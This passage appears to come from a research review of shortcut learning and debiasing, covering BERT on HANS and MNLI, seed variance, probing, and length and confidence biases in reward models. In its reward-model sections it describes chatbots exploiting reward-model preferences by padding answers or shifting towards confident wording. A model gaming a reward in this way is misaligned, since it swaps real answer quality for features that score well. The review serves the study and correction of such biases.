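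Training time may be the reason. He and colleagues trained ordinary BERT for four epochs (passes through the data) but DRiFt for eight, because the debiased models converged slowly. Tu and colleagues, including He, later fine-tuned ordinary BERT for up to 20 epochs and kept the version with the best in-distribution accuracy. It averaged 62.5% on HANS (standard deviation 3.4 points), compared with 53.8% in earlier work. MNLI accuracy levelled off after about three epochs, but HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth.

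The rare counterexamples in MNLI explain the delay. Tu and colleagues tracked the non-entailed training pairs in which the premise contains at least 80% of the hypothesis's words. The loss on these pairs took more than 15 epochs to approach zero, much longer than the average loss took. A developer who ends training when MNLI accuracy stops improving will therefore do so before BERT has learned from the examples that matter most for HANS.

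The two papers used the same software library and learning rate, so 62.5% is a reasonable estimate of what He and colleagues' BERT could have reached without debiasing. On that estimate, longer training could account for about 11 points of DRiFt's 17-point gain.

Training time may also help explain the conflicting results for hypothesis-only bias models. DRiFt reached 67.0% on HANS with a hypothesis-only model, only 4.5 points above the long-trained BERT, and 65.4% with the bag-of-words model. The three bias-only models led to similar overall scores, although the hypothesis-only model can't detect word overlap. A shared cause such as training time would explain this similarity. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained for three epochs both with and without debiasing, and their hypothesis-only model had no clear effect on HANS.

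Training time can't fully explain the difference, because their ordinary BERT scored 10 points higher after three epochs than He and colleagues' did after four. Learning rates may matter too. Utama and colleagues, whose baseline was also above 61%, used a rate 2.5 times as high as He and colleagues' on MNLI, which moves the parameters further in each epoch. But the papers differ in other ways, so this is only a guess.

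Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained every method for three epochs and still found a gain from overlap-based debiasing, so differences in training time don't explain the gain. A larger model gained more without any debiasing. In Tu and colleagues' tests, BERT-large scored 71.4%, above every product result in the table.

Longer training helped much less on PAWS, where BERT reached only 36.1%, compared with 33.5% in earlier work. QQP has only 247 non-duplicate pairs in which both questions use exactly the same words, and PAWS needs more such examples than HANS does. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 examples from each test, accuracy quickly reached 100% on HANS but rose slowly to around 90% on PAWS. PAWS sentences are also longer than HANS sentences, averaging 20.7 words compared with 9.2, and have more complex grammar.

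### Differences between seeds

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, measured how much results on HANS vary by chance. They fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the starting weights of the final classification layer and the order of the training examples. Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93% of the MNLI examples.

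On non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs from HANS, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% across runs, with a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points. It varied most, from 4% to 76%, on pairs with a prepositional phrase, such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" and "The doctors saw the manager". It varied almost as much, from 0% to 66%, on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". No run scored above 4% on passive sentences, or above 14% on the non-entailed subsequence pairs as a whole.

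McCoy and colleagues suggest that many different solutions fit the training data equally well, so small chance differences determine which one a run reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later work on the same 100 models by Juneja and colleagues. They found that the models that did relatively well on lexical overlap and those that failed lie in separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

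On familiar data, variation between runs can come mostly from the choice of test examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs of BERT on MRPC, a paraphrase dataset. Test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but with an unlimited test set it would have been an estimated 0.21 points. The 15% of runs that did best on validation data beat the average on test data by only 0.09 points. The choice of test examples can't explain the variation on HANS, where the lexical-overlap category has 5,000 non-entailed pairs. With that many pairs, it would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.6 points, so nearly all of the observed 12 points reflects real differences between the trained models.

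These figures give a rough standard for judging gains. The non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs make up a sixth of HANS, so their spread adds about 2 points to the standard deviation of the overall score. Two five-run averages can therefore easily differ by 2.5 points by chance. The product's gains on HANS are all larger than that, but many differences between debiasing methods are not. Within the lexical-overlap category, even a 15-point difference between two such averages is unreliable.

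Mendelson and Belinkov reimplemented the main debiasing methods in one codebase and trained each with five seeds. Ordinary BERT scored 38.9% on non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs, with a standard deviation of almost 19 points. All eight debiased versions scored higher, from 53.2% to 75.3%. Chance could explain the smallest gain, from confidence regularization, but not the largest, from focal loss with a very small BERT as the bias-only model. All eight also improved on subsequence pairs. The paper gives no results for entailed pairs, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from a general shift toward predicting non-entailment.

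### Choosing settings on the test set

HANS has no development set, and held-out MNLI examples can't replace one because they contain the same bias as the training data. Researchers have therefore often tuned their methods on the shifted test set itself. Clark and colleagues tuned their entropy penalty this way, and Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tuned the exponent of focal loss, gaining 2.7 points on HANS by trying five values.

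Selecting the best-scoring setting can produce a gain of that size by chance. Suppose a developer trains one model with each of five equally good settings, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the five will on average score 2.3 points above their true mean.

Leaving a method untuned can also make a comparison unfair. Utama and colleagues used the default penalty for Learned-Mixin because they had no suitable data for tuning it. Learned-Mixin gained 3.8 points on HANS and only 0.5 on the second version of FEVER-Symmetric. Confidence regularization had an advantage because it has no such setting.

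*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* shows how badly tuning on test data can go in visual question answering. The VQA-CP benchmark also has no official validation set, and the answer frequencies in its test set are roughly the reverse of those in training. Teney and colleagues tried a simple penalty that anyone might have proposed as a debiasing method. It pairs each training question with a random picture and trains the model to give the original answer a low score. They chose the penalty's weight by overall test accuracy, as other researchers had done.

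Accuracy on the VQA-CP test rose from 38.8% to 55.4%, exceeding that of Learned-Mixin with its entropy penalty. Nearly all of the gain came from yes-or-no and number questions, where favouring unusual answers helps. Accuracy on the remaining questions rose from 44.0% to 44.2%. An even cruder trick, forbidding the model to give its most likely answer, raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 43% to 82%.

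The usual check for side effects missed most of the accuracy loss. Researchers normally retrain a method on VQA v2, which has more balanced answers, and measure its accuracy there. By that measure, the penalty lowered accuracy by 2.7 points. When Teney and colleagues tested the original model on 8,000 questions held out from the VQA-CP training data, the drop was 10.5 points, from 64.7% to 54.2%. They recommend always testing the same trained model both on data that resembles its training set and on data that doesn't. Studies of HANS already do this by reporting MNLI and HANS scores for the same training runs.

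In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) examined HINT and SCR, two methods that train a model to base its answers on the parts of a picture that people consider relevant. They repeated the training with the relevant and irrelevant parts swapped, and again with randomly chosen parts. The table gives average accuracy on VQA-CP over five runs.

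| Parts of the picture used in training | HINT (%) | SCR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Relevant, according to people | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, changed every epoch | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The human guidance made no measurable difference. Shrestha and colleagues suspected that both methods work by making the model fit its training data less well, so that it relies less on which answers are common. They tested this with a penalty that pushes the scores of all answers, including the correct one, towards zero. With the penalty applied to 1% of the training data, the model reached 48.9% accuracy.

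*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) defends the general approach. The models receive features extracted from the picture, and these often lack the object that the question is about. Training a model to use the right part of the picture can't help if that information is missing. In the paper's experiments, such methods were much more effective once the training and test conditions took this into account. The 2020 result is therefore strong evidence about where those particular gains came from, but weaker evidence about whether visual guidance can work.

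A researcher could easily run a similar control for text by shuffling the bias-only model's predictions among the training examples and then training the product as usual. Any gain on HANS that remained after the shuffle could not come from knowing which examples are biased. Utama and colleagues came close to such a control when they tested distillation without softening, which produced about 3 of the 8 points that confidence regularization gained on HANS.

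### Reading the bias from inside the model

Better results on a shifted test show that a model's answers have changed, but not what has changed inside it. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues compared losses on individual examples and found that the debiased models' losses correlated less with the bias-only model's than ordinary BERT's did. This is encouraging but unsurprising, since the training objective directly promotes it.

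Mendelson and Belinkov looked at BERT's internal representations instead. If debiasing makes a model ignore a cue, one might expect the cue to become harder to detect there. They tested this in three steps:

1. Remove the trained model's classification layer and keep the vector that BERT passes to it for each sentence pair.
2. Mark each pair according to whether it contains the cue. For overlap, the premise must contain every word of the hypothesis. For subsequence, the hypothesis must be an unbroken stretch of the premise. For negation, the hypothesis or claim must contain one of 27 words such as "no", "never" or "isn't". Keep equal numbers of pairs with and without the cue.
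3. Train a linear classifier, called a probe, to detect the cue from the vector alone. BERT itself doesn't change.

The probe's accuracy is a crude measure, because it was already 89% for overlap after ordinary training. Mendelson and Belinkov therefore rely mainly on compression, which Voita and Titov proposed for probes in 2020. It measures how many bits it takes to send the yes-or-no marks to someone who already has the vectors. Without a probe, each mark takes one bit. With a probe, the sender divides the data into blocks and sends the first 2% at one bit each. The probe then trains on everything sent so far, and its predictions encode the next block. A mark to which the probe gives a probability of 0.9 costs 0.15 bits, and one to which it gives 0.1 costs 3.3. With $N$ marks in total and $N_1$ in the first block, compression is

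$$C=\frac{N}{N_1-\sum_{i>N_1}\log_2 p_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the probe gave to the correct mark for example $i$. A high value means that the probe learned to detect the cue accurately and from few examples. The overlap task for MNLI has 18,542 training pairs. A compression of 3.2 means sending their marks in about 5,800 bits, and a compression of 4.9 means about 3,800.

The table shows average results for BERT on MNLI over five seeds. The HANS columns give accuracy on non-entailed lexical-overlap and subsequence pairs. Every debiased model in the table except confidence regularization trained jointly with its bias-only model.

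| Training and bias-only model | Overlap: compression | Overlap: HANS (%) | Subsequence: compression | Subsequence: HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, random weights | 1.4 | – | 1.4 | – |
| Pretraining only | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary training | 3.2 | 38.9 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Product, overlap features | 4.0 | 65.3 | 4.2 | 17.4 |
| Focal loss, overlap features | 4.0 | 67.4 | 4.4 | 28.4 |
| Confidence regularization, BERT trained on 2,000 examples | 4.6 | 53.2 | 4.3 | 18.4 |
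| Product, very small BERT | 4.2 | 73.1 | 4.3 | 27.2 |
| Focal loss, very small BERT | 4.9 | 74.0 | 4.7 | 57.6 |

Ordinary training on MNLI made both cues easier to detect than they were after pretraining, and every debiasing method made them easier still. Strengthening the correction also made them easier to detect, with compression rising for both cues when Mendelson and Belinkov raised the exponent of focal loss from 1 to 4. The largest increase in compression was for negation on SNLI, where focal loss with a hypothesis-only model raised compression from 3.5 to 5.2 and accuracy on the hard subset from 80.5% to 82.9%.

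They also measured whether the methods that improved robustness most also made the bias easiest to detect. The correlation was positive in six of seven combinations of cue and dataset, ranging from 0.29 to 0.76 in those six. But with only six to eight models in each correlation, none is statistically significant at the 5% level. The simpler comparison with ordinary BERT is better evidence, because compression rose in nearly every case.

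The seventh correlation, for negation on MNLI, was −0.257. Debiasing still made the cue easier to detect there, but it had little effect on robustness. All seven debiased models had higher compression than ordinary BERT (2.60 to 2.85, compared with 2.42), while accuracy on the hard subset barely changed. The model with the highest compression, trained with confidence regularization, scored 76.6%, compared with 76.7% for ordinary BERT.

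The real exceptions are two models trained on SNLI. Confidence regularization lowered compression for overlap from 4.6 to 4.2, and focal loss with a separately trained small BERT lowered it to 4.1. Both methods also lowered compression for subsequence. Both models did better than ordinary BERT on the non-entailed HANS pairs, so a model can become more robust without making the cue easier to detect.

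A model can encode a cue in an easily detectable form without misusing it. Mendelson and Belinkov themselves say that the increase is "not necessarily a bad trait". To compare "The actor was paid by the judge" correctly with another sentence that uses the same words, a model has to register the overlap before it can work out that the roles are different. Negation is an even clearer case, because any model that interprets "not" correctly must represent it somewhere. The probe detects only whether a negative word is present, so it can't distinguish a model that interprets negation correctly from one that treats every "not" as a sign of contradiction.

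Higher compression could reflect better understanding, but it could also reflect over-correction. In a product of experts, the main model sometimes learns to treat a cue as evidence against the label it usually indicates, as it did with Clark and colleagues' planted tokens. To do that, the model has to detect the cue.

Mendelson and Belinkov looked for signs of better understanding by probing the MNLI models for nine general sentence properties, such as tense, word order and whether the subject is plural. On average, the debiased models differed little from ordinary BERT. Compression for tense, for example, went from 2.38 to 2.52. Debiasing therefore made mainly the cues easier to read from the representation. These probes don't test whether BERT can work out who did what to whom, which HANS requires.

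The distinction between representing a cue and misusing it matters less if the information is itself harmful. If a representation reveals a writer's demographic group, another classifier that reuses the representation can discriminate even if the original classifier doesn't. Mendelson and Belinkov consider their finding potentially alarming for social biases, although they tested only dataset biases.

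Ravuru and Srivastava tried to erase cues from BERT's representations, but this did not make the model more robust, which supports the view that a cue's presence is a poor measure of harm. They also tested the model by editing a cue out of a text while keeping the correct label. This measures misuse of the cue more directly than a probe does.

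## Known biases in large language models and reward models

Most of the classifiers in these experiments have no more than a few hundred million parameters. Current language models have billions, and developers usually prompt them instead of fine-tuning them on MNLI. Results for BERT therefore don't show whether larger models rely on the same cues.

### HANS scores of larger models

Some larger models do badly on HANS. *C2PO* (Feng, An et al., 2025) reports 65.1% for a prompted GPT-4 and 57.1% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. Guessing gives 50%, and McCoy and colleagues' Mechanical Turk workers scored 76%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 82.2% in Alavi's experiments. It is far smaller than GPT-4, so differences in prompts and scoring probably explain part of the gap. The three models date from 2023 to early 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to the strongest models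 of late 2026.

The share of HANS pairs that a model labels as entailment is more useful than its overall score, which doesn't show whether the errors come from word overlap. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), fine-tuned models predicted entailment for 94.7% of HANS pairs. Only half of the pairs are entailed, so the models' accuracy was at most 55.3%. Adding a structured representation of each sentence's meaning to the text mostly switched the models' default answer to non-entailment, which they chose for about 87% of pairs, limiting their accuracy to about 63%.

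### Hypothesis cues in 2026 models

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) provides better and more recent evidence on hypothesis cues. It tested eight language models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7, on sentence pairs with whole classes of words removed. People find many pairs difficult or impossible to label without the nouns, but the models often still labelled such pairs from MNLI correctly. Qwen3.8-27B scored 88.9% on intact MNLI pairs and kept 63% of its margin over chance without the nouns, for an accuracy of about 68%. On Adversarial NLI, whose writers tried to fool trained models, it kept only 29% of its margin.

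The models might have memorised MNLI. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 316 new pairs with premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses, either in MNLI's style or under instructions to avoid the best-known cues, and volunteers checked the labels.

Without nouns, all eight models kept more of their margin on the MNLI-style pairs (50–75%) than on the cue-free pairs (37–57%). With only nouns and verbs left, which removes words such as "not" and "never", the seven models tested kept less on the MNLI-style pairs (42–59%) than on the cue-free pairs (62–74%). The cue-free hypotheses are also longer, but length alone would not easily explain this reversal.

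On intact text, the models scored 98–100% on the MNLI-style pairs and 93–98% on the cue-free ones, an average difference of only 3 points. These pairs are easy, because Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept only those for which every annotator had chosen the intended label. The test is also milder than HANS, which makes cues misleading instead of removing them.

### Reward models and length

A reward model gives a numerical score to an answer that a chatbot might produce. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label showing which answer people preferred. They then train the chatbot to produce answers with high rewards. If $r_w$ is the reward of the preferred answer and $r_l$ that of the rejected one, the usual loss is

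$$L=-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

This is the ordinary cross-entropy loss for a classifier that predicts which of two answers is better. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% probability of being better and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer's reward is 2 points higher, its probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13.

The best-known bias is toward length. If annotators tend to prefer longer answers, a reward model can lower its loss by rewarding length. Training a chatbot to earn high rewards can then turn this mild preference into a habit of padding. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Singhal and colleagues in which a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement from real reward models.

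Length is probably not the only such cue. Ravuru and Srivastava ran their automatic search on RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, and found human-readable surface features that correlate with the preferred answer. They did not test whether any reward model uses these features.

### A product of experts for length

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained a reward model in a product of experts with a second model that was meant to capture length. Let $\Delta_m$ and $\Delta_b$ be the reward differences that the main and bias-only models give for a pair. Multiplying the two preference probabilities and renormalising gives

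$$p_c=\sigma(\Delta_m+\Delta_b).$$

The paper's printed formula takes logarithms of the rewards, which are undefined for negative rewards. Suppose the bias-only model gives the longer answer an 80% probability and the main model gives each answer 50%. The gradient on the main model's reward difference then shrinks from 0.5 to 0.2 if people preferred the longer answer, and grows to 0.8 if they preferred the shorter one.

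The bias-only model is a language model with 560 million parameters. Its input is the prompt and answer rather than a number for the length, with random noise added to the word embeddings, which should blur the meaning but leave the length intact. The main model has 7 billion parameters and a lower learning rate. Both train together, as in Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' method, but the bias-only model has no loss of its own, only the combined loss. Nothing in this objective stops the main model from learning length, so the method depends on the smaller model learning it first.

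Shen and colleagues then used the main model alone as a debiased reward model to train chatbots. Training made the answers of a chatbot based on Alpaca 34% longer with an ordinary reward model and 14% longer with the debiased reward model. Human judges preferred the chatbot trained with the debiased model, which scored 57% against the other, counting ties as half a win. Ordinary training lengthened the answers of two other chatbots, based on LLaMA and BLOOMZ, by only 7% and 2%, so there was less added length to correct.

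The reward model changed less. For LLaMA, the rank correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.26 to 0.24, and for BLOOMZ it fell from 0.39 to 0.24. In tests of four BLOOMZ sizes, the bias-only model predicted people's preferences almost as accurately as the main model (66.7% against 67.5% at the largest size). Either length predicts preferences nearly as well as everything else in the answer, or the bias-only model had learned much more than length. If it had, the product also weakened the main model's training on legitimate evidence, as happened with He and colleagues' bag-of-words model.

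### Subtracting the bias after training

Huang and colleagues correct a finished reward model instead of training a new one. They assume that its reward for an answer $x$ is the sum of a true reward and a term that depends only on the answer's length $c(x)$:

$$r(x)=r^*(x)+b(c(x)).$$

To estimate the second term, they fit a smooth curve of reward against length over many scored answers and subtract it. Suppose answers of about 2,000 characters average a reward of 1.2, and answers of about 500 characters average 0.4. A long answer with a reward of 1.0 then drops to −0.2, while a short one with a reward of 0.6 drops to 0.2, so the short answer now scores higher. Subtracting the curve serves the same purpose as dividing by the probabilities of a bias-only model whose only feature is length.

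The correction is valid only if longer answers are, on average, no better than shorter ones. If people prefer some long answers because they are more complete, the curve also includes that legitimate preference, and subtracting the curve makes the reward worse.

On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two answers, the correction reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length across 33 models from 0.29 to 0.02. When Huang and colleagues combined the curve with a fixed penalty per character, average accuracy rose by 3.1 points, and the worst result was a loss of about 1 point. Correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on a single processor.

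They also used corrected rewards to choose training pairs for two chatbots. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which GPT-4 compares answers and a statistical adjustment controls for length, the win rate was about 9.5 points higher for Llama-3-8B and 7 points higher for Gemma-2-9B than with uncorrected rewards. A fixed length penalty produced most of this gain. In one Llama experiment, the win rate was 41.0% with the original rewards, 48.4% with the penalty and 50.5% with the fitted curve.

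### When one bias replaces another

Removing a reward for length can also change other model behavior. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning and subtracted a per-token length penalty from the reward. The table compares results with no penalty and with the strongest penalty, averaged over four seeds. The fourth row gives the probability that the model states higher confidence in a correct answer than in a wrong one.

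| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Accuracy on open-ended questions (TriviaQA) | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Confidence ranks correct above wrong | 0.72 | 0.65 |

Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have considered the penalty a success. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the problem. A test of whether the model abandons its answers under pressure from the user showed no significant change.

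Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They attribute it to reward models also favouring confident wording, so that when longer answers stop raising the reward, training pushes the chatbot towards confidence instead. A more direct explanation is that expressing doubt takes words, so a model trained to be brief leaves it out. Their definition covers both explanations, because it requires only that another irrelevant feature changes and true quality doesn't improve. The experiment used one small model and a fixed penalty, so it doesn't show that a product of experts has the same side effect. But the result resembles that of Zhao and colleagues, whose image classifier seemed to rely more on backgrounds when watermarks were unavailable.

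The usual tests can miss such a change because they score a fixed collection of answers, while training moves the chatbot towards answers that the collection may not contain. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a better score can't solve this problem. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction, true reward and test collection, but different starting chatbots. The correction succeeds in one case, succeeds but increases a different bias in another, only replaces one bias with another in a third, and removes too much in the last. Every score computed on the fixed collection is identical in all four cases, even if it uses the true reward.

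Lamparth and colleagues also prove that developers can distinguish the four outcomes by measuring true quality and all other irrelevant features in the answers of chatbots trained with and without the correction. The result follows almost directly from how they define the outcomes, and developers rarely have a perfect measure of quality or a complete list of biases. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user) in the trained chatbot. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported results to show that it removed a bias without increasing another.

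They also retested Huang and colleagues' correction on five reward models. On AlpacaEval, the average absolute correlation between reward and length across all prompts fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest models favoured shorter ones after the correction, and for three of them this preference was stronger than the original length bias. The preference among answers to the same prompt matters more, because chatbot training compares such answers. When they used the corrected rewards to pick the best of several answers, the length-adjusted win rate rose for two reward models and fell for two. On mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one of the five.

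### What an improved score proves

Weon and Kang (2026), in *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, examine a more general version of the correction, residualization, which uses regression to predict a model's score from surface features and then subtracts the prediction. Their clearest experiment uses code, because running a program's tests shows whether it is correct, and adding comments doesn't change what it does.

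A public reward model scored a terse correct program above a commented faulty one only 50.7% of the time, compared with 61.5% when the correct program had the comments instead. Subtracting the surface component reduced this gap from 10.8 points to 3.7 and hardly changed how strongly the model favoured correct code. None of the corrections based on length alone closed the gap. The full correction did not transfer reliably to new code formats. Of the three formats Weon and Kang held out, it reduced the effect of one, over-corrected for another and made the third worse.

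For NLI and question answering, they worked mainly with existing examples instead of controlled edits, and looked at the ones that a classifier using only surface features gets wrong. In several settings, the corrected scores agreed with human labels better than before on these examples but worse on the full data. Choosing examples on which the cue fails favours any method that removes the cue. The hard subsets of SNLI and MNLI are built the same way, so a gain there is also weak evidence that a classifier has improved overall.

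The correction may be unnecessary for some newer models. Weon and Kang's threshold for applying it was that surface features explain about 5% of the variance in scores. In four tests of current language models as judges, the features explained less than that.

### Contrasting valid reasoning with a shortcut

C2L contrasts a text with a copy that hides its causal word. C2PO, short for "causal-contrastive preference optimization", contrasts two explanations of how to answer the same question:

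1. GPT-4o receives the question and the correct answer, and writes step-by-step reasoning $r^+$ based only on the content.
2. A second prompt asks for a rewritten version $r^-$ that reaches a wrong answer by using a named shortcut, such as word overlap or the assumption that doctors are male.
3. The main model trains to make $r^+$ more probable than $r^-$.

Like a bias-only model, the second step requires someone to name the bias first. The score of a piece of reasoning $r$ is its average log-probability per token, multiplied by a constant $\beta$. If $\Delta$ is the score of $r^+$ minus that of $r^-$, the loss is

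$$L=-\lambda\log\sigma(\Delta)+(1-\lambda)\max(0,\delta-\Delta)^2.$$

The first term is the pairwise loss of a reward model, which flattens out once the model scores the valid reasoning clearly higher. The second term keeps increasing the difference until it reaches the margin $\delta$, much as C2L's contrastive loss does. Feng and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 and $\delta$ to 1, so the average log-probabilities per token would have to differ by 10 to reach the margin. The tokens of the valid reasoning would then be about 22,000 times as probable, on average, as those of the biased reasoning. A trained model is unlikely to reach that, so in practice the second term stays active throughout training.

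After training on 15,388 such triples, LLaMA-2-13B scored 95.9% on HANS and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B scored 99.6%. With DPO, a standard method that trains directly on preferred and rejected answers, they scored 57.9% and 51.2%. But some of the triples came from HANS. The test pairs were new, though they shared patterns with the training pairs because HANS is built from 30 templates. McCoy and colleagues had already brought BERT to nearly 100% by adding HANS-like examples to its training data. The DeepSeek model also scored above 96% with three other preference methods, so the special loss isn't needed for a high score.

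Results on data that contributed no triples are less impressive. On StereoSet and WinoBias, two tests of social stereotypes, the DeepSeek model scored 60.1% and 50.1% with C2PO, the same as with the best competing methods. But LLaMA-2 scored 67.2% on StereoSet with C2PO, against 64.0% with the next best method. The MNLI results are unclear, because Feng and colleagues report 98.1% for the DeepSeek model in their main comparison but 65.9% in a comparison with GPT-4.

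Adding C2PO to each of four other training methods raised the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 1.5 to 7.3 points. Training against shortcuts therefore did not weaken the model's arithmetic, and the reasoning examples may have improved it.

### Averaging over edited inputs

*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) alters the model's input and leaves the model unchanged. The user names a shortcut and lists its possible values, such as "man" and "woman" for the subject of a biography. An editor produces one version of each test text for each value, keeping everything else the same. The model classifies all the versions, and the method averages the probabilities.

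Suppose that there are two labels and that the shortcut $s$ is independent of the rest of the text given the label $y$. Then the model's log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, split into two parts:

$$\operatorname{logit} p(x,s)=\operatorname{logit} f^*(x)+\log\frac{P(s\mid y=1)}{P(s\mid y=0)}.$$

Here $f^*(x)$ is the probability of label 1 from the relevant content alone. The formula is a product of experts, with one score for the content and one for the cue. It relies on the same assumption as Clark and colleagues' derivation. DRiFt trains a main model to provide the content score. Matton and colleagues instead vary the cue score and average over it.

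For example, suppose the content gives label 1 a probability of 73%, and one gender appears in 95% of training texts with that label and 5% of the others. The model then predicts 98% for the version of the text with that gender and 12% for the version with the other. The plain average is 55%, which is on the right side of 50% but too uncertain. Matton and colleagues prove that averaging with fixed weights always preserves the ideal ranking of texts, although the probabilities may be wrong. Recovering the 73% requires weighting each version's prediction by how likely its gender was in training texts with the same content, here 71% and 29%. Matton and colleagues estimate these weights from the probability that the language model gives to each version of the text.

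They tested six models from the Gemma 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. In one task, the model judged whether a mathematical solution was correct, and the shortcut was a stated opinion such as "I think this solution is incorrect". In the other, it decided whether a biography described an attorney or a paralegal, and the shortcut was gender. The link between shortcut and label was strong in the fine-tuning data and reversed in the test data. The table gives the probability that the model ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so chance is 0.5. The fine-tuned models were trained on the full text as well as the label.

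| Method | Solutions, fine-tuned | Occupations, fine-tuned | Solutions, prompted | Occupations, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.062 | 0.271 | 0.113 | 0.762 |
| Equal weights | 0.700 | 0.913 | 0.609 | 0.792 |
| Weights from the model | 0.745 | 0.930 | 0.621 | 0.793 |
| Fine-tuning on balanced data | 0.688 | 0.938 | – | – |

The prompted results are direct evidence of shortcut use in models not fine-tuned on a biased dataset. When the stated opinions tended to contradict the truth, the models ranked an incorrect solution above a correct one 89% of the time. Averaging over the opinions removed the models' dependence on them, but the score was still only about 0.61, so the models were poor at judging the solutions anyway. Gender influenced the prompted models much less, so there was little to gain from removing its influence.

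The weights from the model are less reliable when fine-tuning covers only the label. In that case, they gave 0.814 on occupations, compared with 0.945 for equal weights. Matton and colleagues therefore add three checks that need no labels, and use equal weights if any check fails. Choosing the weights this way gave 0.945 on occupations and 0.725 for the fine-tuned models that judged solutions.

The method needs no training data and no access to the model's parameters, but it runs the model once for every value of the shortcut. It also requires a shortcut that an editor can change without changing the evidence. A pronoun or a user's opinion usually meets that condition, but the word "not" doesn't, because removing it can change the correct label. Changing the word overlap between two sentences means rewriting at least one of them, which can also change the evidence.
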